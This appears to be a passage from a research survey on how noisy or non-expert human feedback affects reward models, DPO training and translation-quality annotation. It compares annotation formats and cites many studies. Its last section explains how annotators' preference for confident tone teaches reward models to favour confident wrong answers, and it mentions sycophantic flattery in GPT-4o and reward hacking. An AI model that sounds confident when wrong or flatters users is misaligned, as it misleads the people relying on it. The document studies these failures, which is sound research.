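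Reinforcement learning builds the same selection into the system itself. Developers usually penalise the system for moving too far from where it started. With this penalty, the ideal result of training, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give in *When Human Preferences Flip*, is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward model scores the fluent mistranslations one point above all other translations, training raises their share from 2% to 13% when β is 0.5, and to 53% when β is 0.25. Random flips would have shrunk the gaps between scores and made training less effective, but would not have favoured these translations in particular.

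Asking the same annotators to judge the new outputs may not correct the problem, because they now see more of the kind of item they tend to get wrong. If the difficult items in the voting example grew from a fifth of the total to half, a majority vote of three annotators would be right 57% of the time, down from 70%.

Wu tested best-of-*N* selection with the damaged reward models. For each of 200 prompts, a language model generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from a growing number of them. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. The more labels the study had reversed, the less this score improved as the number of answers grew, and with 50% of labels reversed, the selections were no better than random. Every damaged reward model's own scores still rose steadily.

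That rise is expected, because the highest of 64 scores will nearly always exceed the highest of four, even if the scores are meaningless. A developer therefore can't treat a rising reward as evidence of improvement. Training on eBay's star ratings likewise raised the predicted ratings, but BLEU barely changed. Wu's test couldn't reveal errors that the original annotators shared, because the model that served as the standard had also learned from human labels.

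### Distorted ratings in machine translation

Nguyen and colleagues replaced human raters with a formula to test how much noise a translation system can tolerate. They treated BLEU scores for single sentences as an expert's ratings, then distorted them to imitate three features of human judgement. For each language pair, the system translated about 165,000 sentences once each and received one score per translation. Training on undistorted scores raised its average score by 2.8 points for German to English and 1.1 for Chinese to English.

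| Distortion | How they simulated it | Effect on the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse ratings | Rounded the score to a few levels | None with six or more levels; still at least one point with only two |
| Variable ratings | Added random error based on Mechanical Turk workers' ratings | None at up to a fifth of the workers' variance; about 30% smaller at the full amount |
| Harsh or lenient ratings | Raised the score, from 0 to 1, to a power | At most 10% smaller in most cases; 35% smaller for the harshest raters on Chinese to English |

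The system kept most of its improvement even when single ratings were as erratic as those of real crowd workers, because random error that averages to zero does not change the expected update. It makes individual steps less accurate, but these inaccuracies largely cancel out over many thousands of steps.

The third distortion, raising scores to a power, is a very mild kind of systematic error because it makes every rating harsher or more lenient without changing the order of the translations. Only extreme harshness does much harm, since a power of four turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008 and leaves almost no difference between a poor translation and a mediocre one. A rater who can't read the source, however, may score a fluent mistranslation above a clumsy but correct translation. No setting in the experiment reversed the order in this way, so the results provide little evidence about how well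 training would survive such errors.

Nguyen and colleagues also assumed that random error depends only on a translation's average rating, but they acknowledge that real error probably depends on the sentence too.

### Flipped preferences in language models

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did a similar experiment with preferences. They used a model with 770 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to summarise Reddit posts and continue conversations. A much larger reward model chose between pairs of the small model's outputs, and the researchers treated its choices as correct. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of these choices and trained the small model on the result. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred the small model's new outputs to those from before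 training.

At flip rates below 30%, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, with a win rate above 50%, but did harm when the preferences were completely random.

This curve roughly matches the flip formula. For a fixed amount of data, a flip rate of 30% is equivalent to keeping about 16% of the preferences with no flips, 40% to keeping 4%, and 45% to keeping 1%. If the original dataset is large, even 16% may be enough, which would explain why the early losses are small.

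Gao and colleagues trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself, using the score

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\ln\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

An output's score is high if training has made it more probable. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that random flips shift the preferences a DPO model learns by exactly the formula above. In practice, the losses vary a great deal:

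| Model and task | Measure | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, conversation | Accuracy | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 |
| Mistral-7B, conversation | Win rate | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, conversation | Win rate | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | Win rate | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | Win rate | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 |

The first row, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), gives the percentage of unseen pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher. The other rows come from Liang and colleagues, who had GPT-4 compare the trained models' outputs with either an older OpenAI model's answers or the summaries in the dataset.

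Noise hurt performance on summarisation more than on conversation, which Liang and colleagues attribute to summarising being a more objective task. DPO also generally did worse after two or three passes over the noisy summary preferences than after one, probably because the model had begun to memorise the flipped preferences. The flip formula doesn't cover this because it assumes that a model learns only the overall proportions.

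The data in the column without added flips isn't clean either. Wu and colleagues suspect that the conversation data already contained errors, because a noise-resistant training method improved their results even without added flips. They also report that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators on only 63% of comparisons. If both groups erred independently and equally often, this would mean a flip rate of about 25%. Adding 20% more random flips to such data would bring the total to 35%, since some of the new flips would undo old ones, and adding 40% would bring it to 45%. The measured loss would then come from making bad data worse, and starting with accurate preferences could help more than the table shows.

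More recent models show similar resilience to random flips. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports a test of Qwen-3-1.7B with 40% of its training preferences flipped. After ordinary DPO, the model still beat its earlier version in 62% of comparisons according to GPT-5, and in 63% according to three human annotators who judged 100 examples.

### Do random flips resemble human mistakes?

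Random flips of preference labels are easy to add and control, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes them as a standard way to simulate noisy, subjective or contradictory annotations. But they make the simulated annotator as likely to get an obvious comparison wrong as a subtle one, and no kind of answer is more likely than another to fool it.

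*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real preference noise typically depends on the item, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. It estimates that 39% of the preferences in HH-RLHF are noisy, compared with 48% and under 4% in two other public collections, SHP and HelpSteer. The SHP figure can't be a random flip rate. If 48% of the labels had flipped at random, no model could have an error rate below 48%, yet Gao and colleagues list a reward model with an error rate of 26% on SHP. Unless the two figures come from very different parts of the collection, either the estimate is much too high or many of the supposed errors follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

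Errors can depend on the item without doing more harm than random ones. Gao and colleagues also tested noise that mostly affected pairs of similar quality, and it did about as much harm as random flips at the same overall rate. In one version, they divided all the differences between the true scores by a constant before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. This made choices between close outputs nearly random, but the better output in every pair was still more likely to be preferred. A model that learned from enough of these preferences would recover the true scores on a compressed scale.

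Wu got a very different result from Gao and colleagues by reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps. The smaller reward model then disagreed with the one trained on undamaged data on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% for training on completely random labels. The results probably differ mainly because Wu reversed every close pair, so the data consistently favoured the wrong answer when scores were close. Surprisingly, reversing the 30% with the largest gaps, where preferences were clear, produced disagreement on only 23%. Wu suggests that reward models learn mostly from close pairs, but the experiment used only one dataset.

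Xu and colleagues scored each pair with a formula based on features such as the length of the answers and how predictable their wording was, then flipped the pairs whose score passed a threshold. Similar pairs therefore tended to flip together. In one dataset, where the preferred and rejected answers differed greatly in style, flipping 10% of the pairs lowered a DPO model's accuracy at recognising the better answer only from 99% to 94%, but the win rate of the answers it wrote against those of its earlier version fell from 87% to 34%.

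On Xu and colleagues' second dataset, the win rate fell from 67% to 56% at a flip rate of 20%, then rose to 64% at 40%, even though accuracy kept falling. They also didn't run random flips at the same rates for comparison, so their results don't show that the pattern of the flips alone caused the collapse on the first dataset. They generated that pattern using a formula with random starting values. They also assume that annotators form the right preference and that distraction or tampering then corrupts it, which doesn't describe someone who lacks the knowledge to judge.

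Random noise also lowers accuracy more on difficult tasks. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters after replacing some of its labels with random ones. About half of the random labels should point the right way by chance, so replacing 50% of the labels corresponds to flipping about 25%. Raising the share of replaced labels from 25% to 50% lowered accuracy from 72% to 62% on reasoning tasks, but only from 88.5% to 87.8% on safety tasks. If non-experts also make more mistakes on reasoning tasks, their labels will be noisiest on the tasks where noise most reduces the reward model's accuracy.

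### Evidence from real annotations

Human preferences can agree with a task's programmed reward less often than random choices would. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined people's preferences between recordings of a simulated robotic hand manipulating a pen. These preferences contradicted the programmed reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. At these rates, collecting more preferences would steer training further from the programmed goal. The annotators weren't necessarily careless, since they may have preferred smooth or natural movement when the program rewarded something else, but the effect on training is the same as that of a shared error.

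Similar problems can arise when questions have objectively correct answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training in which a program checks a model's answers against stored solutions. It describes real annotation errors as systematic and ambiguous, and wrong stored solutions as a more persistent problem than faulty checking programs, which engineers can often fix.

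Recording errors can also reverse preferences without anyone noticing. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the website presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People noticed only 9% of the time, and many explained why the answer they had originally rejected was better. Asking annotators to review their own choices would catch few reversals. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ratings from language models. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Someone found the bug only months after the release, while inspecting the data by hand. A bug like this is systematic if it affects the same kind of answer every time.

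Errors also depend on the annotator. Suppose half the annotators flip 10% of their preferences and the other half choose at random. The average flip rate is 30%, so a developer who treats all annotators alike needs 6.25 times as much data as with perfect annotators. If the developer could identify the careless half and discard their work, they would need about 3.1 times as much, counting the discarded data. But agreement with the majority is a poor way to find careful annotators when errors are shared. On the items where each non-expert is right 40% of the time, an expert who is always right would disagree with a majority of three in 65% of cases. A filter based on agreement could easily remove the expert first.

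## Which kinds of feedback need an expert?

A bilingual reader may notice that a translation is wrong without being able to identify the wrong word, or may identify the word without knowing what should replace it. More detailed feedback requires more skill, and whether it is worth collecting depends on how training uses the detail and which errors a less qualified annotator misses.

### Ratings and preferences

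To rate a translation properly, annotators have to read both languages and weigh different kinds of error against each other, but they don't have to locate or explain the errors, so ratings are cheap. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate that an MQM annotation can cost up to ten times as much as a plain score, because it takes longer and annotators trained in MQM can charge twice as much. Preferences require the same knowledge as ratings. Seeing two versions together helps annotators notice a difference, but they still have to understand the source to judge which version matches it.

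Besides missing fluent mistranslations, people who give plain scores may be too strict about style. In WMT's 2023 campaign, the human translation from English to German ranked in the second group of systems by plain scores, but clearly first by MQM annotations of the same translations. About 60% of the errors MQM annotators found in it concerned fluency or style, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect these weighed too heavily in the plain scores.

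### Marking the wrong words

Annotators who mark errors in a translation have to find each one, but they don't need to know the right word. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared marking errors with correcting them. The ten annotators were native German speakers with advanced English. Eight were studying translation or interpreting and two were studying computational linguistics, so the results don't show how lay people would do. Each worked on 300 sentences from TED talks that a general machine translation system had translated from English to German. They marked errors in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between the two methods for the rest. They weren't allowed to use dictionaries.

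The markings give each word of the system's translation its own weight in training, which maximises

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{t}\delta_t\,\log p_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})$$

over all the annotated sentences. Here *x* is the source sentence, *ŷ*ₜ is word number *t* of the translation, and *ŷ*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the words before it. The weight δₜ is −0.5 if the annotator marked the word and +0.5 otherwise. If someone marks "thought" in "I thought my usual talk", training makes "thought" less likely after "I" and makes the other four words more likely. A poor rating would have made all five less likely.

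The marking doesn't include "gave", so the system has to find a better word from what it already knows. It also learns "my usual talk" as a continuation of "I thought", because the wrong word stays in the sentence. A correction avoids both problems because the system trains on "I gave my usual talk" as if it were a reference translation, with every word counted as right.

In the results below, a higher BLEU score and a lower translation edit rate (TER) are better.

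| Further training | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| All corrections (1,035 sentences) | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 57.9 |
| Markings (1,042 sentences), weights +0.5 and −0.5 | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Markings, weights 1 and 0 | 24.4 | 57.5 |
| Random markings | 24.1 | 58.1 |
| One weight per sentence, from the corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| One weight per sentence, from the markings | 24.5 | 57.6 |

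Markings improved the system as much as corrections did and took far less work. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, and required 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. (The paper exaggerates considerably when it concludes that marking takes "several orders of magnitude" less effort.) A fifth of the corrections took about as long to collect as all the markings but improved the system less. When the researchers varied the amount of data, markings became the more efficient choice after about five and a half hours of annotation.

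Three bilingual raters then compared 120 new translations from each trained system with the original system's versions. They preferred the new translation 49% of the time after training on corrections and 43% after training on markings. With so few translations, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The last two rows of the table weaken the argument that marking helps by showing where the errors are. For these, the researchers discarded the positions and gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words that the annotator had marked or corrected. The system improved almost as much. But these weights came from people who had gone through each sentence word by word, and someone who only rates the sentence may read less carefully. The researchers also don't report a run that rewarded every word in every sentence equally, so part of the improvement could come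 from further training on translated talks rather than from the annotations.

Annotators agreed less about markings than about corrections, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20 for markings and 0.54 for corrections, measured on the share of words affected. They were also less consistent with their own earlier markings (0.52) than with their own corrections (0.82). They couldn't mark missing words or show that words were in the wrong order. For example, when the system left "ordinarily" out of "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife", annotators had no word to highlight. Given the choice between the two, annotators marked 62% of sentences. Many said they marked when a word was wrong and corrected when something was missing or out of order.

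### Highlighting the correct words

Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed that users instead highlight the parts of a translation that are right. They expected non-experts to do this quickly and precisely, and to find it more intuitive than giving a number. They didn't test this on people. Their simulated user compared each translation with a reference and highlighted the longest run of words the two had in common. In training, highlighted words had a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.

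| Feedback on the system's own translations | BLEU, German to English | BLEU, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| No feedback, all words rewarded | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Best sentence-level feedback | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Correct parts highlighted | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| Half of the correct words left out | 31.9 | 38.1 |
| 10% of highlighted words wrong | 32.0 | 38.1 |
| 25% of highlighted words wrong | 31.5 | 37.2 |
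| 50% of highlighted words wrong | 30.9 | 35.6 |

Feedback on which words were right improved translation by up to 2.6 BLEU points more than sentence-level feedback did, a much clearer advantage than in the later study with real annotators. But the 2.6-point gain came from English to Spanish, where the simulated user made no mistakes and gave feedback on 1.5 million sentences, compared with about a thousand in the later study.

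One example shows how the system improved without seeing any corrections. It had trouble with the German word "vorüber", and after training without feedback it translated "The crisis is over" as "The crisis is above all". The training data contained nine sentences in which the reference translated this word as "over", and the original system had got three of them right. Highlighting rewarded those three, and the system then translated the crisis sentence correctly. This kind of feedback can only reinforce what the system already sometimes gets right.

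The last four rows matter most for non-experts. Leaving out half of the correct words did about as much harm as wrongly highlighting one word in ten. An unsure user can therefore skip a word with little harm, but highlighting a fluent mistranslation does more. Readers who don't know the source language are likely to highlight such mistranslations, repeatedly and on the same kinds of word, whereas the simulated mistakes were random.

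Missing something does more harm when annotators mark errors. With weights of +0.5 for unmarked words and −0.5 for marked ones, training rewards every error the annotator overlooks. This is a reason to ask less expert annotators to highlight what they are sure is right.

### Severity and category

To assign a severity, an annotator must have some idea of how an error would affect a reader. To assign a category, the annotator must also learn a list. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) report that the core version of MQM has 8 categories and 36 subcategories, and they find some of these redundant or oddly placed. For example, an unjustified euphemism counts as a mistranslation rather than a style problem.

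Even professionals apply these labels inconsistently. Kocmi and colleagues asked annotators with MQM experience to repeat their work after two months, and only 29% of the errors overlapped with ones the same person had marked before. Of the overlapping errors, about 64% had the same category and 58% the same severity. Assigning severities at random in the same proportions would give 56% agreement, since about two-thirds of all errors were minor.

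A developer could use severity ratings in training by penalising a reversed meaning more than a clumsy phrase. Error categories have no obvious place in the training formula, but they help developers decide what to fix. In the English–Russian annotations by Popov and colleagues, errors of meaning were about half as common as errors of form, such as grammar and style, but more serious on average (3.9 compared with 2.7 on a five-point scale).

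Error Span Annotation (ESA) keeps the severity labels but drops the error categories. Annotators use a special marker for missing words and give each segment an overall score from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect). Researchers rank systems by these scores, on the theory that people judge a segment more carefully just after marking its errors.

Kocmi and colleagues claim that ESA takes 32% less time than MQM and doesn't need annotators trained in MQM. They tested it on English–German translations by 12 systems and one person. Eight bilingual speakers and a separate group of ten translators used ESA, while ten professionals with MQM experience used MQM.

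The 32% time saving comes from averaging each annotator's median time, which gives 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM. Pooling all the annotations gives 29 and 38 seconds, a saving of 23%. Different people used the two schemes, so some of the difference may be due to the annotators. Pay accounts for a larger saving, because the MQM annotators earned twice as much per hour. With both savings, an ESA segment would cost between 34% and 39% as much as an MQM segment.

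The claim about expertise holds up well for ranking systems. ESA and the new MQM annotations each ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as WMT's original MQM annotations. But the study covered only one language pair and included no crowd workers.

The error markings are less convincing. On the same translations, the bilingual speakers marked 0.45 errors per segment, the translators 1.00, the new MQM annotators 0.53, and WMT's original MQM annotators 3.37. The study's trained MQM annotators therefore marked hardly more errors than the untrained bilingual speakers, so they are a weak standard for comparison. Rankings based only on the ESA markings were also worse than those based on the scores.

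As an attention check, the researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words. ESA annotators marked only 56% of these passages, compared with 76% for MQM. Yet they gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for MQM, so they had evidently noticed many of the problems without marking them. The missing marks do little harm when the scores are used to rank systems, but training on the marks would reward the unmarked nonsense. ESA from bilingual speakers is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to training them with word-level feedback.

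### Same scheme, different annotators

The English–Russian study by Popov and colleagues tested ESA with in-house evaluators who were native Russian speakers with advanced English and were not required to have training or experience in translation. On translations from WMT's 2024 campaign, they marked 3.34 errors per segment, while the campaign's own ESA annotations contained 0.65. They spent a median of two and a half minutes on each segment, compared with a reported 34 seconds for the campaign.

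*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes the campaign's annotators as professional translators, so lack of training can't easily explain their sparse markings. Time and care are more likely explanations. Seeing eight translations of each passage together may also have helped the in-house group.

Thirteen professional translators then annotated the same translations using RATE, a scheme with five levels of severity, about ten categories, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. They averaged over six minutes and 4.66 marked errors per segment. Their markings covered 65% of the errors the in-house group marked, while the in-house group's markings covered 52% of the errors the professionals marked. The professionals seem to have found more, but they also had more time and used a different scheme.

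*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same company, separated some of these causes. Three experts used RATE to annotate each of 600 English–Russian translations chosen to be difficult to judge. Two of the experts served as the standard. The researchers compared the third expert with each of them and averaged the results, then did the same for bilingual speakers without translation training. These speakers also used RATE, and saw the two translations of each passage either side by side or one at a time.

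Recall is the share of the standard's errors that an annotator also marked, and precision is the share of an annotator's markings that matched an error in the standard. An overlap of a single character counted as a match. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The last column gives the percentage of pairs in which the annotator's markings favoured the same translation as the standard.

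| Annotator | Recall | Precision | F1 | Recall, serious errors | Better translation identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
| Bilingual, side by side | 39.3 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 55.7 | 68.0 |
| Bilingual, one at a time | 31.8 | 46.4 | 37.7 | 49.8 | 65.0 |
| WMT campaign | 12.3 | 61.9 | 20.6 | 26.6 | 42.7 |

Showing the bilingual speakers both translations side by side raised their F1 by 5.1 points. That is nearly twice the remaining gap of 2.7 points between them and the expert, so by this measure the display mattered more than training in translation. The change also added no cost. For 10,000 segments, the researchers estimate $6,500 for bilingual speakers who see both translations, $6,865 for bilingual speakers who see one at a time, and $48,920 for experts. A developer who can't afford experts should change the display first.

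But F1 gives a clumsy phrase the same weight as a reversed meaning, and expertise still matters most for the most harmful errors. The display raised recall of serious errors by 5.9 points, and the expert's recall was another 9.6 points higher. The expert also had a 7.3-point advantage in identifying the better translation, compared with a 3.0-point gain from the display.

It's also hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from expertise. Both groups had the same training in RATE and attended a session to align their standards, so the bilingual speakers were better prepared than typical crowd workers. Experts spent a median of 14 minutes on each segment, while bilingual speakers spent 5. The bilingual speakers might have narrowed the gap if they had spent longer.

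The campaign's 20.6 isn't a fair measure of its annotators' ability, because they used ESA and worked much faster. Their precision was the highest in the table. The experts agreed that most of what they marked was an error, but they left nearly all the other errors unmarked.

Song and colleagues found that side-by-side display also made professionals' error markings more consistent, even between systems they had not seen together. The proportion of shared errors that they marked in both translations rose from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English, and from 46% to 64% for English to German. Comparing translations may have made the professionals more alert to errors in general.

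### Markings as examples for a model judge

*Beyond Prompts* also tested how different annotations affect a language model that marks errors. With written instructions and no examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 39.3. Adding examples from a WMT campaign lowered the average to 37.0, and all three runs were worse than using no examples. Sparse examples may teach a model to overlook errors. A mismatch in format is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because experts had converted the WMT annotations to the study's categories and severities.

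Examples annotated by a single expert didn't help either, with an average F1 of 38.8. Only annotations that several experts had discussed and agreed on brought a consistent improvement. Two of these, chosen to cover most of the categories and severities, raised F1 to 44.8. The model needed so few examples that a developer could afford to have several experts check each one.

The same approach gave an F1 of 48.7 with the newer GPT-5.4 and 52.1 when one model merged the reports of three. Both scores are above the expert's 45.5, and the estimated costs for 10,000 segments were $85 and $1,720 respectively. However, the models tended to highlight longer passages, which makes an overlap more likely. Under a stricter rule that gives credit in proportion to the overlap, the expert scored about 40, higher than any of the three models alone. The expert's markings also identified the better translation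 more often than the merged report did (75% against 69%).

Even the experts' markings were incomplete, or at least open to influence. When experts reviewed their work with the merged report in view, they marked an average of 7.0 errors per segment, up from 5.6. The researchers didn't check whether the additions were right. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) provides evidence that revising existing markings improves them, but only for professional translators.

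### Corrections

Correcting a translation takes the same knowledge as marking it, plus the ability to write a replacement that fits. The correction gives the model the right word in context. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, point out that each correction also contains a preference, because the editor wrote the new version to be better than the old one. They got their best results by training first on the corrections as references and then on these preferences.

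Corrections can contain errors too. In *Correct Me If You Can*, the annotators left 26% of sentences untouched when marking but only 0.3% when correcting, and changed more than twice as many words as they marked. One translation called a thick forest "dicker Wald" and needed only one change, from "dicker" to "dichter" ("dense"). The annotator also replaced "Es war" ("it was") with the longer "Es handelte sich um". Training on such unnecessary edits teaches the system to avoid good wording.

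The annotators also missed errors of meaning when the sentence read well, even though they were mostly translation students and had the source in front of them. The system had changed the name of a program from "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the misspelling stayed in the correction. Missing an error in a correction is worse than missing one in a rating, because the system is trained on every word of a corrected sentence as if it were right. Someone who knows only English would leave "I cancelled my usual talk" unchanged, and the system would be trained on it as a reference.

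Corrections also become less useful as systems improve, because editors keep much of the wording they start with. *StalePO* (2026) compared English–Hindi corrections with the older system's output, which the editors had worked from, and with a newer model's translations. Turning the old output into the correction required editing about 43% of the words, compared with 52% for the newer model's translations. Training a strong model on old corrections therefore pulls it towards a weaker system's phrasing. Using them as test references can also penalise a better translation for being different.

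### Fresh translations

Writing a translation from scratch requires the most skill and usually costs the most, but machine output doesn't influence the wording. In the eBay simulation, training on reference translations scored 2.0 and 3.8 BLEU points higher than training on highlights of correct words. The test favoured references somewhat, since BLEU measures similarity to them.

An amateur's translation could easily be worse than the machine's, and paid workers may copy a machine's output, as some did when correcting online courses. Even a professional's translation may no longer be better in every respect. The professionals in the first English–Russian study rated the best system higher than the human reference for accuracy, 83.7 to 80.8 out of 100, but rated the reference higher for fluency, 87.1 to 84.1. Training the best system on such references might make its Russian more natural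 but less accurate.

### Matching the format to the annotator

No study compared all these formats with the same annotators, so the last column of the table is partly a judgement based on results from separate studies. "Bilingual" means someone who reads both languages well but has no training in translation.

| Format | What the annotator must know | What the model can learn | Likely non-expert mistake | Who should give it |
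|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Both languages, and how much errors matter | How good the whole output is | High scores for fluent mistranslations | Bilinguals for clear differences, experts for close ones |
| Preference | The same, for two outputs | Which output is better | Choosing the smoother or more literal version | Bilinguals for clear differences, experts for close ones |
| Error marking | Where the errors are | Which words to avoid | Leaving serious errors unmarked, so that training rewards them | Bilinguals with time and side-by-side display, experts for serious errors |
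| Severity | How an error affects the reader | Which errors to penalise most | Treating a change of meaning as minor | Experts, preferably more than one |
| Category | A detailed list of error types | Little directly, but it guides developers | Confusing similar types | Trained annotators, only if developers will use the categories |
| Correction | The right wording in context | What to write instead | Polishing the style and keeping the wrong meaning | Professional translators |
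| Fresh translation | How to translate the whole text well | A complete alternative | Producing something worse than the machine's version | Professional translators, with a check against the best system |

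## What do non-experts miss when they judge language-model answers?

A bilingual person can check a translation against the source text, but someone who judges a chatbot's answer about drug interactions or tax law usually sees only the question and the answer. They have to know the facts already or look them up, and a worker paid per item earns less per hour if they take the time to check.

### Who labelled the first assistants

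In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), freelance workers hired through the data company Scale chose the best of several texts written by a language model. They agreed with the researchers 38% of the time on summaries and 44% on a sentiment task. These rates look poor partly because there were more than two options, so random choices would have matched less than half the time.

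Later projects mostly asked annotators to compare pairs of answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid annotators agreed with the researchers on 73% of pairs. On the part of the data where the researchers could test it, taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement from 72% to 77%. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), their screening favoured annotators who agreed with the researchers, and the annotators they chose agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

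In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic checked crowd workers less and let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would compensate. When it first reviewed its workers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. It chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by the quality of their choices between answers. Those choices matched the researchers' only about 63% of the time.

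With chance agreement at 50%, the 73% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46 and the 63% to about 0.26. However, researchers can also be wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement to new cases from those who provide independent evidence, for example about whether an answer is true. Agreement with the designers is a sensible test for the first role, but annotators in the second need some way of knowing the facts.

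Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, a problem they could have found without any expertise by clicking on the links.

### How a reward model learns to prefer confidence

People who choose between answers without checking them rely on what they can see, such as how long an answer is, how well it reads, how sure it sounds, and whether it agrees with what they already think. These cues can be informative, because a person who explains something fluently and without hesitation often does know more about it. They cause problems when a developer trains a model on choices that depend on them.

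Suppose annotators compare a correct answer with a wrong one. In one pair out of five, they check the facts and always choose correctly. In the other four, they judge by tone and choose the more confident answer 90% of the time. Overall, they choose the correct answer with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 if it sounds more confident, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 if the wrong answer does.

Let *c* be the number of points a reward model adds for correctness and *s* the number it adds for confidence. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives

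$$c+s=\ln\frac{0.92}{0.08}\approx 2.44,\qquad c-s=\ln\frac{0.28}{0.72}\approx -0.94$$

so *c* is about 0.75 and *s* about 1.69. A confident wrong answer scores 0.94 points more than a hesitant correct one. This assumes that the reward model can recognise a correct answer at all. If it can't, it will learn only about tone.

Agreement figures might not reveal this. If the correct answer is the more confident one in 70% of pairs, these annotators choose correctly in 92% of those pairs and 28% of the rest, or about 73% overall (0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.28). Annotators in the early projects agreed with researchers or each other about as often, yet the annotators in this example checked the facts in only a fifth of cases.

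Once training has made the model sound confident in every answer, confidence no longer helps annotators tell right answers from wrong ones. The same annotators, working just as carefully, then choose correctly only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time.

There is evidence for each of these cues. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports that untrained evaluators were most likely to focus on fluency and other surface features. Users' preference for answers that agree with them probably contributed to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three language models checked 28,402 responses from preference data for inappropriate agreement with the user. They flagged between 31% and 42% of the responses, but their kappas with each other were only 0.29 to 0.41. Such agreement seems common in preference data, but the measured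 rate depends heavily on which model does the checking.

### Assertive answers and factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much a confident tone matters. The study first examined what people reward when they give a single overall score. Crowd workers on Prolific checked 900 texts for ten types of error, while a separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models or taken from existing human references.

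Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, so training on these scores would reward a model more for answering than for being correct. People also gave higher scores to longer answers, until the text began to repeat itself.

The workers were evidently paying some attention, because when the researchers slipped in an answer to a different question, they rated it lower than the genuine answer over 97% of the time. But they also marked more factual errors in these misplaced answers, even though being off-topic doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form an overall impression, which then influences the errors they think they see.

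In the second experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the answers. The researchers also marked errors in a sample of 300 answers and treated their own markings as the expert standard. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents request: crowd | Misrepresents request: researchers |
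|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
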